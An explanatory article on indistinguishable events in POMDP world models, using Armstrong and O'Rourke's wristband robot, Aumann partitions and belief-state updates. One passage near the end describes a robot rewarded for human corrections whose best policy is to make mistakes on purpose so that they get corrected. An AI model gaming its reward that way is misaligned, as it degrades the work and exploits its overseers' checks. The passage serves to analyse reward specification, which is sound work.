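# Indistinguishable events in an agent's world model, and what they mean for its decisions and its reward

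## What it means for two events to be indistinguishable

Two events are indistinguishable to an agent when nothing it could do or observe would make it consider one more probable than the other. The events can still differ in fact. Suppose a machine tosses two fair coins in a sealed box that the agent can never look inside. "The first coin landed heads" and "the second coin landed heads" are separate events, and exactly one of them happens half the time. But whatever the agent does, it always assigns each a probability of 1/2.

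The agent may even know that the coins came out differently. Put a lamp on the box that lights up when they match. If the lamp stays dark, the agent is certain that one coin shows heads and the other tails, and it still has no reason to favour either. An agent that maximises expected reward works only with such probabilities. A prize of 10 for heads on the first coin is worth 5 to it, a prize of 10 for heads on the second is worth 5 too, and no plan does better with one prize than with the other. (A prize that depends on both coins at once, say 10 if they differ, is another matter, since the lamp gives evidence about that.)

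### World models, histories and policies

A precise definition of indistinguishable events starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of an agent that acts in a world it only partly observes. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) gives a typical definition of a POMDP, which consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities that connect them, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Which events an agent can tell apart doesn't depend on what it wants, so we can leave out the reward function and the discount factor. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) leaves out the reward function and treats any reward the agent receives as part of what it observes.

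A world model, written $\mu$, has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and three sets of probabilities: $T_0(s)$ for the starting state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the present state and the agent's action, and $O(o \mid s)$ for the observation given the state. A state is a description of the world at one moment. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) adds the usual assumption that this description includes everything relevant to predicting the next state, so once the present state is known, the past doesn't improve the prediction.

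The world starts in a state $s_0$ and the agent receives an observation $o_0$. It picks an action $a_1$, the world moves to $s_1$, the agent receives $o_1$, and so on. The agent never sees the states. What it has is its history, $h_t = o_0 a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$, the sequence of observations and actions so far. A complete history runs to the last turn. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Together, the world model and the policy fix how probable every history is:

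$$\mu(h_t \mid \pi) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_t} T_0(s_0)\, O(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, T(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)\, O(o_k \mid s_k)$$

In words: take every sequence of hidden states that could lie behind the history, multiply the probabilities along it, and add up the results.

### The wristband robot

*'Indifference' Methods for Managing Agent Rewards* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, 2017, revised 2018) uses an example small enough to calculate by hand. A robot hands out wristbands and later serves drinks, both of which are meant for adults.

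Half of the guests are adults and half are minors. The robot first observes only whether a guest looks like an adult, and appearance is accurate 2/3 of the time. It then gives the guest a wristband, withholds one, or inspects the guest, which reduces its reward but reveals whether the guest is an adult. A human checks the ID of 1% of guests. If the robot has made a mistake, the human corrects it by taking the wristband off a minor or putting one on an adult, and the robot observes both the change and a penalty. If the robot was right, it observes the same thing as it would have without a check. Finally, the robot serves the guest a drink or refuses.

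One complete history is "looks adult, wristband given, wristband still on and no penalty, drink served". One policy is "give wristbands to exactly the guests who look adult, then serve exactly the guests who are wearing one". That policy is deterministic, but a policy may also randomise, for instance by inspecting one guest in ten.

In most runs, the robot never observes the guest's age or whether a turn on which nothing happened included a check.

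### Events and their indicator functions

An event is anything that may or may not happen in a run of the model. A run includes the hidden states, the observations and the actions. "The guest is an adult" is an event, and so is "the human checks this guest". "The robot serves a drink" is also an event, even though it is the robot's own action, and "a minor gets a drink" combines a hidden fact with an action. Boutilier and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whatever moves a system to its next stage. Their events include actions, which an agent brings about, and occurrences the agent does not control, such as the arrival of mail. Both kinds are also events in the wider sense used here.

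In its ordinary meaning, which is also the one in *Missingness-MDPs*, an indicator function returns 1 if a statement holds and 0 if it does not. That suits someone who can see the whole run. An agent sees only its history, and the history may leave the matter open. So the indicator function of an event $X$ takes values anywhere from 0 to 1:

$$I_X(h) = \mu(X \mid h)$$

for each complete history $h$. Take the event "the robot serves a drink". The history contains the answer, so the indicator is always 0 or 1. Now take "the guest is an adult", and suppose that the guest looked adult, got a wristband and kept it. Looks alone make the guest an adult with probability 2/3. The quiet turn afterwards adds a little evidence, because 1 minor in 100 would have lost the wristband. Ruling out that case (1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300) gives (2/3) ÷ (299/300) = 200/299, or about 0.669. Had the human removed the wristband,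 the indicator would be 0.

The policy does not appear in $I_X(h)$. This is obvious for the agent's own actions, which stand in the history. For a hidden starting state, Armstrong obtains it from Bayes' rule:

$$\mu(s_0 = s \mid h) = \frac{\mu(h \mid s_0 = s, \pi)\, \mu(s_0 = s)}{\sum_{s'} \mu(h \mid s_0 = s', \pi)\, \mu(s_0 = s')}$$

The agent chooses its actions based only on the history, so every term in this fraction contains the same product of action probabilities, and the product cancels. A robot that gives wristbands to everyone and one that gives them only to guests who look adult must therefore draw the same conclusion from the same history.

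Some sequences of actions and observations are not possible histories. In the robot's world, a wristband never vanishes without a penalty, so no policy can produce "wristband given, wristband gone, no penalty". *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), which deals with teams of agents, also warns that a model's probabilities may exclude some histories that can be written down. Armstrong sets the probability of a starting state to 0 if no policy could lead from that state to the history, but this is a convention, and comparing events on an impossible history would only compare such conventions.

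Two events $X$ and $Y$ are indistinguishable in a world model when $I_X(h) = I_Y(h)$ for every complete history $h$ that some policy can produce. Armstrong and O'Rourke state this notion in Appendix A.1 of the 2018 revision and use it without a numbered definition.

Two events can start with equal probability and still be distinguishable. Suppose the human decides whom to check by drawing a number from 1 to 100 out of sight, and checks the guest when the number is 1. "The number was 2" and "the number was 3" are indistinguishable because neither leads to a check or leaves a trace. "The number was 1" starts with the same probability, 1/100, but a penalty raises its probability to 1 and lowers that of the other two to 0.

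Two events are distinguishable if some policy would let the agent tell them apart, even if the agent follows a different one. Armstrong describes a small model with two equally likely starting states that give the same first observation. The agent has two actions. The first leads from each starting state to a different, visible outcome. The second leads to one of two outcomes at random, whatever the starting state was. An agent that takes the second action never learns where it began, and its probabilities for the two starting states stay equal. Starting in one state is still distinguishable from starting in the other, because the agent could have found out by taking the first action.

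Some events only sound different. "The human checks, and the guest then has a wristband" and "the human checks, and the guest is an adult" happen in exactly the same runs, because the human corrects every mistake. They are therefore the same event and have the same indicator function. The hidden coins are a more interesting case because one can land heads without the other.

### Looking the same, being equally probable, and making the same action best

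Two events are not necessarily indistinguishable just because two states look the same. Even when two events are indistinguishable, it may still matter which of them happened.

Two events can be distinguishable even if their states always produce the same observations. If the sealed box holds a single coin, weighted to land heads 70% of the time, the agent observes nothing whether it lands heads or tails. But the events "heads" and "tails" have indicators of 0.7 and 0.3 on every history, so an agent that has to bet at even odds should bet on heads. Observation doesn't change the odds between two states that always look the same, and those odds need not be even at the start. Indistinguishable events can also contain states that look different. With two fair coins and the lamp, "both heads" lights the lamp and "only the first heads" does not. Both states belong to the event "the first coin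 landed heads", which is indistinguishable from "the second coin landed heads".

Suppose next that the agent must name one of the two fair coins and wins a prize if that coin shows heads. Naming the first coin would be best if the agent knew that the first had landed heads, and naming the second would be best if it knew only that the second had. The two events therefore make different actions best, even though they have the same indicator function. But the agent never learns enough to use this difference, so it may as well name either coin.

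The wristband robot is an example of the opposite case. "The human took the wristband off" and "the guest is a minor" both make it right to refuse the drink, but their indicator functions are far apart. If the guest looked like a minor, got no wristband and drew no penalty, the first event certainly did not happen, while the second has a probability of 200/299. A robot could refuse drinks in response to either event, but the first is the only one it always recognises.

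### Information sets and partitions

Game theorists used a simpler account, based on information sets. An information set is a collection of points in a game where a player has to move but cannot tell which of the points they are at. John von Neumann introduced the concept with poker in mind. A poker player who holds two kings is at the same information set whatever the opponent holds, so the player has to make one choice for all of those possibilities. The same moves must be available at every point in the set, because a difference would help the player tell the points apart.

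The game theorist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, used the same idea to describe belief. He starts from a set of possible states of the world with a probability for each, and represents a person's information by a partition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* define a partition as a collection of subsets that do not overlap and together make up the whole set. These subsets are the cells. When the true state is $\omega$, the person learns which cell contains $\omega$, written $P(\omega)$, and learns nothing else. The person knows an event $E$ if the whole cell lies inside $E$, because then $E$ holds in every state that the person still considers possible. Where the cell lies partly inside an event $A$ and partly outside, the person has a probability for it:

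$$p(A \mid P(\omega)) = \frac{p(A \cap P(\omega))}{p(P(\omega))}$$

An event is observable when it is a union of cells. Each cell then lies wholly inside or outside the event, so the person always knows whether the event happened. An event is hidden when it contains only part of some cell, because in that cell the person can't tell whether it happened.

Aumann uses an example with four equally likely states, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, to make a point about what two people know of each other's beliefs, but it also shows how indistinguishability depends on information. Person 1 has the cells $\{\alpha, \beta\}$ and $\{\gamma, \delta\}$; person 2 has $\{\alpha, \beta, \gamma\}$ and $\{\delta\}$. Let $A$ be the event $\{\alpha, \delta\}$. Each of person 1's cells has one state inside $A$ and one outside, so person 1 gives both $A$ and its negation a probability of 1/2 in either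 cell. The two events are therefore indistinguishable to person 1, although exactly one of them is true. Person 2 can distinguish them, because person 2 gives $A$ a probability of 1/3 in the larger cell and 1 in the smaller, and gives its negation 2/3 and 0.

A step in Aumann's proof shows why it is enough to compare events cell by cell. If $A$ has probability $q$ in each of several cells, then $p(A \cap P_j) = q\,p(P_j)$ for each cell $P_j$, and adding these up gives $A$ probability $q$ on their union. The same addition works when the probabilities vary from cell to cell, so two events that are equally probable in every cell are equally probable given any union of cells, and no coarser information can separate them. For an agent that gathers information turn by turn, two events that are equally probable given every complete history are therefore equally probable given every shorter history.

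### When observations are noisy

A partition of the states of the world can't represent what an agent can tell apart once its sensors make errors. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that has fetching the mail as one of its jobs. Outside the mail room, it cannot tell whether there is any mail. A partition can represent this by putting "in the hallway, mail waiting" and "in the hallway, no mail" in the same cell. But even in the mail room, the sensors occasionally fail to detect mail that is there. The same state then leads to the reading "mail" on one occasion and "no mail" on another, so it doesn't belong in any single cell.

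The indicator function still applies here because it is a probability conditional on the history, which includes the sensor's reports. Suppose that mail is waiting half of the time, and that the sensor misses it in 1 case out of 10 and never reports mail that isn't there. After the reading "mail", the indicator of "there was mail" is 1. After "no mail", it is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11. The event is hidden because it remains uncertain after a reading of "no mail", even though a reading of "mail" settles it.

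Partitioning whole runs instead of momentary states restores the cells. The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* sets up Aumann's model this way. The elements are complete possible histories of the world, an event is a set of histories, and two histories share a cell if the observer has exactly the same information in both. To update on new evidence, the observer sets the weight of every excluded history to zero and scales up the rest so that the weights sum to 1 again.

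In the wristband robot's earlier calculation, the guest looked adult, got a wristband and kept it without a penalty. Three kinds of run fit this history: an adult whom nobody checked, an adult whom the human checked, and a minor whom nobody checked. Their probabilities are 198/299, 2/299 and 99/299. The first two add up to 200/299, the probability that the guest is an adult, and the second is the probability that the human checked. A union of cells is now a set of runs that the agent can recognise from its complete history, and an observable event is one whose indicator is 0 or 1 on every possible complete history.

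Armstrong brings the noisy case still closer to Aumann's by proving that, for any world model and any finite number of turns, there is a second model in which chance affects only the starting state. Neither a single agent nor several agents sharing the world could tell the two models apart. In the second model, the starting state specifies every later chance event. For the mail robot, it might specify that the sensor will miss the mail on the third turn. Everything after the starting state is deterministic, so if the agent's policy is deterministic too, each history corresponds to a set of starting states, which is a cell in Aumann's sense.

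The rewriting can make a model much larger. The general construction turns one of Armstrong's examples, which has five states, two actions and a single choice, into a model with 488,281,250 states, although he can build an equivalent by hand with eight. The rewriting also shows that an agent's partition of the starting states depends on its policy, whereas Aumann's people are given theirs. In the model with two starting states that look the same, one action puts them in separate cells and the other leaves them together.

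## Testing whether two events are indistinguishable

We can test whether two events are indistinguishable by calculating both indicators on every complete history that some policy can produce. If the indicators disagree on even one of these histories, however improbable, the events are distinguishable.

### How to run the test

Start by separating the possible histories from the impossible ones. The probability of a history under a policy splits into two factors:

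$$\mu(h \mid \pi) = W(h) \prod_{k} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})$$

The product on the right contains the agent's choices. $W(h)$ is the sum, over sequences of hidden states, of the product of the starting-state, transition and observation probabilities. A history $h$ is possible exactly when $W(h)$ is above zero, because a policy that takes the actions in $h$ produces it with probability $W(h)$. We therefore don't need to check every policy, since a single policy that gives every action a positive probability can produce every possible history.

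Next, let $W_X(h)$ be the same sum, taken only over the sequences of hidden states in which $X$ happened. Bayes' rule then gives the indicator:

$$I_X(h) = \frac{W_X(h)}{W(h)}$$

We then do the same for $Y$ and compare the results. The work grows quickly with the number of turns, but we can often shorten it. If nothing after a certain turn bears on either event, we only need to compare the histories up to that turn.

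### The robot's 48 histories

The wristband robot's model is small enough to go through completely. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the robot the same three actions on both turns. On the second turn, it can serve a drink, refuse one, or take a third action that results in a drink with probability 1/2. There are eight observations: two for the guest's looks, four for the wristband (on or off, with or without a penalty), and two for the drink.

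Eight observations and three actions give 8 × 3 × 8 × 3 × 8 = 4,608 sequences of the right length, but only 48 are possible. The guest looks like an adult or a minor, the robot takes one of three actions, and each combination can turn out in two ways, so there are 12 possible histories by the end of the first turn. Each of these can end in four ways: the robot serves a drink, it refuses one, or it takes the third action and the guest either gets a drink or doesn't.

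The 12 shorter histories are enough to test the events "the guest is an adult" and "the guest is an adult whom a human checked", because the drink has no bearing on either. The model has no state for a check that changes nothing, so Armstrong and O'Rourke add a hidden variable that makes the starting state record both the guest's age and whether a human will check. They rely on Armstrong's concept of equivalent models, since the robot could not tell the enlarged model from the original.

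Out of 600 guests, 200 adults and 100 minors look like adults. If the robot gives them all wristbands, the human checks 2 of the adults and takes the wristband off 1 minor. Of the 299 guests who keep theirs, 200 are adults and 2 are adults whom the human checked, which agrees with the earlier figures of 200/299 and 2/299. The same count gives the other histories:

| First turn | Adult, if the guest looks adult | Adult, if the guest looks like a minor | Checked adult, if the guest looks adult | Checked adult, if the guest looks like a minor |
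|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband given, guest keeps it | 200/299 | 50/149 | 2/299 | 1/298 |
| Wristband given, human removes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband withheld, nothing changes | 99/149 | 99/299 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband withheld, human adds one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot inspects, guest gets a wristband | 1 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Robot inspects, guest gets none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two events agree whenever the human corrects a mistake or the robot's inspection exposes a minor one. They disagree in the other three rows, so they are distinguishable.

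Two of these figures differ from Armstrong and O'Rourke's appendix. For a minor-looking guest who keeps a wristband, they give a probability of 1/299 that the guest is a checked adult. It should be 1/298, because 2 of the 300 minor-looking guests lose their wristbands. For an adult-looking guest who keeps a wristband, they give a probability of 100/299 that the guest is a minor. It should be 99/299, because the probability of an adult is 200/299 and the two must add up to 1. Neither error affects their argument.

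Averaging an indicator over the histories is a quick way to catch such errors. The robot can't change anyone's age, so the average for "adult" must be 1/2 under every policy. Suppose the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, and that of 600 guests, 299 keep a wristband, 1 loses one, 299 go without and 1 gains one. The expected numbers of adults in these groups are 200, 0, 99 and 1, which add up to 300, or half the guests.

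### Why the policy makes no difference to the indicator

The policy cancels out of the indicator for any event in the run, just as it does for a hidden starting state, because $W_X(h)$ and $W(h)$ contain the same product of action probabilities.

Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, derives the same result for hidden states one turn at a time. The next state depends on the present state and the action, and the next observation depends on the state that produces it. The probabilities of the hidden states after a turn can therefore be calculated from the probabilities before it, the action and the new observation, without knowing the rule the controller used to choose the action.

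The argument holds only if the agent remembers its whole history. Suppose a forgetful robot sees a guest with a wristband and no penalty, but doesn't remember how the guest looked or what action it took itself. If its policy is to give wristbands only to guests who look adult, the guest is an adult with probability 200/299. If it gives them to everyone, the probability falls to 100/199, just over one half. If it inspects everyone, the guest is certainly an adult. The forgetful robot therefore has to know its own policy to interpret what it sees, while a robot with a full memory doesn't, because its history includes both the guest's look and its own action.

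*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes the same effect in agents that learn from experience but keep only a summary of the past, such as the last few observations. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow. When the summary leaves out relevant information, these estimates settle on values that depend on how the agent behaved during learning.

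The cancellation also fails if the agent acts on something its recorded history leaves out. Suppose a manager who knows the guests' ages whispers advice to the robot, and the designer forgets to count the whisper as an observation. The robot's decision to give a wristband is then evidence of the guest's age, and the indicator calculated from the recorded history is wrong. The designer can fix this by adding the whisper to the observations.

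### The drink example

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate indistinguishability with the events "the robot chooses to give a drink" and "the guest has a drink". They say these have the same indicator because a guest can get a drink only if the robot gives it out, but this is not true in their model because of the third action.

When the robot takes the third action on the second turn and the guest gets a drink, the indicator of "the guest has a drink" is 1, but the indicator of "the robot chooses to give a drink" is 0 because the robot did not choose to give one. Of the 48 complete histories, 12 end this way. The two indicators agree on the other 36.

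The difference could change what a robot does. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the guest has a drink that the robot did not choose to give. If the two events were indistinguishable, the reward would be 0 under any policy, because both events are visible in the history and would always occur together. In the actual model, the robot can average a reward of 1/2 by always taking the third action.

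The exception is easy to miss because none of the best policies that Armstrong and O'Rourke derive uses the third action on the second turn. With their rewards, choosing directly whether to serve always does better than leaving it to chance. But the definition covers every history that some policy can produce, including those that the best policies never produce.

Removing the third action from the second turn fixes the example. That leaves 24 complete histories. The robot serves a drink and the guest has one in 12 of them, and the robot refuses and the guest has none in the other 12, so the indicators agree on all 24. A designer who wants to keep three actions on both turns can instead make the third action always leave the guest without a drink. Both fixes depend on the model's assumption that only the robot can hand a guest a drink.

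### Equal indicators give equal expected values

Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ pass the test. Then they are equally probable under every policy and from every partial history $h$. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the probability of $X$ from $h$ onwards as an average over the complete histories $h_n$ that could follow:

$$I_X^\pi(h) = \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid h, \pi)\, I_X(h_n)$$

If a complete history has probability zero in this sum, its term is zero. If its probability is above zero, the policy $\pi$ can produce it, so $I_X(h_n) = I_Y(h_n)$ by assumption. Replacing $I_X$ with $I_Y$ therefore leaves every term unchanged, so $I_X^\pi(h) = I_Y^\pi(h)$.

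The proof extends to prizes of varying size. Let the agent receive $r(h_n)$ if $X$ happened and nothing otherwise, where the amount may depend on anything in the complete history. The expected prize is

$$V_X^\pi(h) = \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid h, \pi)\, r(h_n)\, I_X(h_n)$$

and again nothing changes when $I_Y$ takes the place of $I_X$. The prize on $X$ and the prize on $Y$ have the same value under each policy, so the same policies are best for both. Risk aversion makes no difference either. After any complete history, the agent has the same chance of receiving the same amount from both prizes, so it has no reason to prefer one gamble to the other.

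The converse is also true. If the indicators differ on some possible history $h^*$, we can offer a prize of 1 for $X$ that pays only if the complete history is $h^*$, and a matching prize for $Y$. Under a policy $\pi$ that can produce $h^*$, the values of the two prizes differ by $\mu(h^* \mid \pi)$ times the difference between the indicators on $h^*$, which is nonzero because both factors are. So two events are indistinguishable exactly when every prize of this kind has the same value for both under every policy.

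### Why agreement partway through is not enough

Two events can be equally probable at the start and still differ in a way that the agent can use later. A robot that has to bet on "adult" or "minor" before the guest arrives wins half the time, whichever it picks. If it can wait until it sees the guest, it wins two thirds of the time.

Agreement under a single policy is weaker still. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, "the guest ends up with a wristband" and "the guest is an adult" both have probability 1/2. Of 600 guests, 299 keep a wristband the robot gave them, and 1 gets one from the human. But if the robot gives wristbands to everyone, the probability that a guest ends up with one rises to 199/200, while the probability that the guest is an adult remains 1/2.

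This example also shows that the policy matters on partial histories. There, the probability of an event is an average over possible futures, and the policy affects how probable each future is. On a complete history, the agent has no choices left to make, so the indicator doesn't depend on the policy. Two events can have equal averages even though their indicators differ, so the test has to compare complete histories.

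### Replacing an event with an unseen coin

Many different events can share an indicator, so an indicator alone doesn't identify an event. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that one can still always construct an event with a given indicator $I_X$. After the run is over, a weighted coin is tossed that the agent never sees. Its probability of heads is $I_X(h)$, where $h$ is the complete history. The event "the coin lands heads" then has the same indicator as $X$.

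In the robot example, someone would toss such a coin for each guest at closing time. If the guest looked like an adult and was still wearing the robot's wristband, the coin would land heads with probability 200/299. If the human had removed the wristband, the coin would always land tails. The coin depends on the guest's real age only through the robot's history. Still, a robot rewarded for each drink it serves to an adult has the same best policies as one rewarded for each drink it serves to a guest whose coin lands heads.

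The device also simplifies models. Armstrong and O'Rourke represent a hidden fair coin that affects nothing else by setting $I_X(h) = 1/2$ on every complete history. This gives all the same expected values as doubling the number of states to keep track of heads and tails. They then treat the indicator as fundamental and the event behind it as secondary, which is convenient for writing rewards in terms of events.

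### Combinations with other hidden events

The indicators of two events do not determine the probability that both happen. With the two fair coins in the sealed box and no lamp, "first heads" and "second heads" are indistinguishable. "First heads and first heads" is just "first heads", so its probability is 1/2, while the probability of "first heads and second heads" is 1/4. Replacing an event with an indistinguishable one therefore halves the probability of the combination in this example.

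"The first coin landed tails" also has an indicator of 1/2, and it can't occur together with "first heads". Combining each of the three indistinguishable events with "first heads" therefore gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The closing-time coin has the same problem. After the history in which an adult-looking guest keeps a wristband, the guest is an adult with probability 200/299, or about 0.67. The probability that the guest is an adult and the coin lands heads is the square of that, about 0.45.

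Combining events with an observable event is safe. Let $Z$ be observable, so that $I_Z(h)$ is always 0 or 1. Where it is 0, neither "$X$ and $Z$" nor "$Y$ and $Z$" can have happened. Where it is 1, $Z$ certainly happened, so the two combinations are as probable as $X$ and $Y$ alone. In both cases,

$$I_{X \text{ and } Z}(h) = I_X(h)\, I_Z(h) = I_Y(h)\, I_Z(h) = I_{Y \text{ and } Z}(h)$$

Whether the robot with the closing-time coins served a drink is observable, so the robot behaves as it should. A combination with a hidden event can also be safe, but this requires a further fact about the model, such as the hidden event being independent of both $X$ and $Y$ given each complete history. A third fair coin in the box would meet this condition, and "first heads and third heads" and "second heads and third heads" would both have probability 1/4.

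"Or" works the same way as "and". "First heads or first heads" has probability 1/2, while "first heads or second heads" has probability 3/4. "Not" never causes this problem, because the indicator of "not $X$" is $1 - I_X(h)$.

### Differences that come only from the prior

Suppose the sealed box holds one fair coin and one weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The events "the fair coin landed heads" and "the weighted coin landed heads" have constant indicators of 0.5 and 0.6, so they are distinguishable. An agent that wins a prize if the coin it names shows heads should name the weighted one.

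But nothing the agent could observe would support this choice. The difference comes entirely from the prior, the probabilities that the designer wrote into the model at the start. If the designer had put the weighted coin at 0.5, the two events would have been indistinguishable, and no experience inside the model would have revealed a mistake. The test therefore counts both differences that observations create and differences that were already in the prior.

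When the starting state is hidden, odds separate the starting probability from the effect of the observations. Suppose the odds that a guest is an adult start at 1 to 1. Looking adult doubles them, because it is twice as common among adults as among minors. Keeping the robot's wristband multiplies them by 100/99, because every adult keeps it but only 99 in 100 minors do. The odds are then 200 to 99, a probability of 200/299. If 80% of the guests were adults, the same observations would multiply the odds by the same factor, from 4 to 1 up to 800 to 99, a probability of about 0.89. For the sealed coins, every possible history multiplies the odds by exactly 1.

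The choice of model matters because the prior matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. If its estimate is wrong, they advise applying their methods to the estimate, since the agent acts on its own probabilities. For example, two fair coins are distinguishable to an agent that believes one is weighted.

### Events that are nearly indistinguishable

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and a small error in one probability is enough to break it. A looser version allows the indicators to differ by up to $\varepsilon$ on every possible complete history:

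$$|I_X(h) - I_Y(h)| \le \varepsilon$$

The equal-value proof then shows that the probabilities of $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under any policy and after any partial history. Each probability is an average of the event's indicator, and both averages use the same weights, which add up to 1. A prize of 1 on $X$ and a prize of 1 on $Y$ differ in expected value by at most $\varepsilon$, and this bound grows in proportion to the prize.

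Optimising for the wrong event can cost twice as much. Let $\pi_X$ be a best policy for the prize on $X$ and $\pi_Y$ a best policy for the prize on $Y$, and let $V_X$ and $V_Y$ be the values of the two prizes. Then

$$V_X(\pi_X) \le V_Y(\pi_X) + \varepsilon \le V_Y(\pi_Y) + \varepsilon \le V_X(\pi_Y) + 2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps each use the bound once, and the middle step holds because $\pi_Y$ is best for $Y$. The loss can reach $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that one action gives $X$ a probability of 0.52, another gives it 0.48, and both give $Y$ a probability of 0.50. The probabilities of $X$ and $Y$ differ by 0.02 under each action, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$. An agent that optimises for $Y$ is indifferent between the two actions, and if it takes the second, the probability of $X$ is 0.04, or $2\varepsilon$, lower than under the first.

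Sinha and Mahajan present a more general bound with the same factor of 2. In their setting, the agent receives a reward on every turn, with a discount factor $\gamma$ on later ones, and plans with approximate rewards and predictions. If its predictions are exact and its rewards are off by at most $\varepsilon$ on each turn, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The bound divides by $1-\gamma$ because the error can recur on every turn. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 2, while a reward of 1 on every turn would add up to 100 after discounting. If the agent receives only a single prize at the end of the run, the error occurs only once.

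In the robot's world, "the human checks the guest" and "the human corrects a mistake" are nearly indistinguishable events. After a correction, both have an indicator of 1. If there was no correction, the second event has probability 0 and the first has probability 1/298, 2/299 or 1/100, depending on the history. So the indicators always differ by at most 0.01.

Even so, the two events can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the robot's only reward is a prize of 1 for a check. Every policy then earns 1/100, so the robot may as well inspect every guest. If the prize is for a correction instead, the best policy is to make mistakes on purpose, by withholding wristbands from guests who look adult and giving them to guests who look like minors. Two thirds of these decisions are wrong, and the human corrects 1 in 100 of the wrong ones, so the robot earns 1/150. Inspecting everyone would earn nothing,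 a loss of 1/150. This is well within the limit of 0.02, but with a prize of 10,000 the loss would be about 67. A small $\varepsilon$ limits the loss relative to the size of the prize, but the agent may still act very differently for the two events.

The bound must also hold on every history, not just on average. The event "the guest is an adult whom a human checked" has an overall probability of only 1/200, but its indicator is 1 once the human puts a wristband on the guest, so it is not close to an event that never happens.

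Another weakness of near-equality is that it isn't transitive. If three hidden events have constant indicators of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then the event at 0.51 is nearly indistinguishable from each of the others, but those two are 0.02 apart. Fifty such steps lead from a fair coin to a certain event. A designer who replaces one event with another several times therefore has to compare the last event with the original or add up the errors from each replacement.

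## What the agent can condition its actions on

The test for indistinguishable events compares complete histories, which exist only once the run is over. The agent has to act before then, so each of its actions can depend only on the observations and actions up to that point. A reward can depend on the whole run, because Armstrong and O'Rourke define it as a function from complete histories to numbers. The penalty for a wrongly given wristband, for example, depends on a check that happens after the robot has acted.

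Boutilier and colleagues generally let the reward depend on the true sequence of states, including states the agent never observes. The robot can therefore be penalized for serving a drink to a minor even if it never learns the guest's age.

In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) require an agent to make the same choice whenever its past observations and actions are the same, just as a poker player must within an information set. The choice may be random, but its probabilities must be the same in each case. Of 299 guests who look adult and keep the robot's wristband, 99 are minors. If the robot refused a drink to 99 of these guests at random, on average only about 33 of them would be minors.

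### The belief state

A history gets longer with every turn, which makes it hard to plan with. The agent can often replace it with a belief state, $b$, the probability distribution over current states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) split an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which chooses an action based on it.

Suppose that the agent has belief state $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each new state $s'$:

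$$P(s' \mid o, a, b) = \frac{P(o \mid s', a, b)\, P(s' \mid a, b)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

The observation depends only on the new state, so $P(o \mid s', a, b)$ is just $O(o \mid s')$. To get $P(s' \mid a, b)$, take each state the world might have been in, multiply its probability by the probability of moving from there to $s'$, and add up the results. The new belief state is therefore

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

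The denominator sums the numerator over all new states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update is deterministic. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that the next belief state is uncertain only because the next observation is uncertain.

After the first turn, the states in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model record only the wristband and the penalty, so a belief about the current state would no longer include the guest's age. To run the update on the robot's guest, we have to change the model slightly so that each state also records the age.

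The probability that the guest is an adult is 1/2 at the start and 2/3 after the robot sees that the guest looks like one. The robot gives the guest a wristband. Before it observes the result, there are three possible states: an adult with a wristband (200/300), a minor with a wristband (99/300), and a minor whose wristband the human has removed (1/300). The robot then sees that the wristband is still on and that there is no penalty, which rules out the removal and leaves a total probability of 299/300. Dividing by that total gives 200/299 for an adult and 99/299 for a minor, the same figures as before. The robot can calculate these without remembering how the guest looked, because the belief state of 2/3 already takes that into account.

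A belief state can also change while the observation stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. After one move east without reaching the goal, the probabilities of the first, second and fourth cells are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same observation, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think it is at the east end, because a move east from the second cell would probably have reached the goal.

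### Why the belief state is enough, and when it is not

The past affects the future only through the current state. Two histories with the same belief state therefore give the same probabilities for everything the agent will observe, as long as it takes the same actions from then on. If the reward on each turn depends only on the current state and action, the expected reward is the same too:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s, a)$$

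So a plan that is best after one of these histories is also best after the other. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward function $\rho$ looks strange, since it seems to reward the agent just for believing that it is in a good state. But if the agent's model of the world is correct, the belief state contains the true probabilities, and $\rho$ gives the agent's true expected reward. The agent can't increase its reward by choosing what to believe, because the update formula determines its beliefs.

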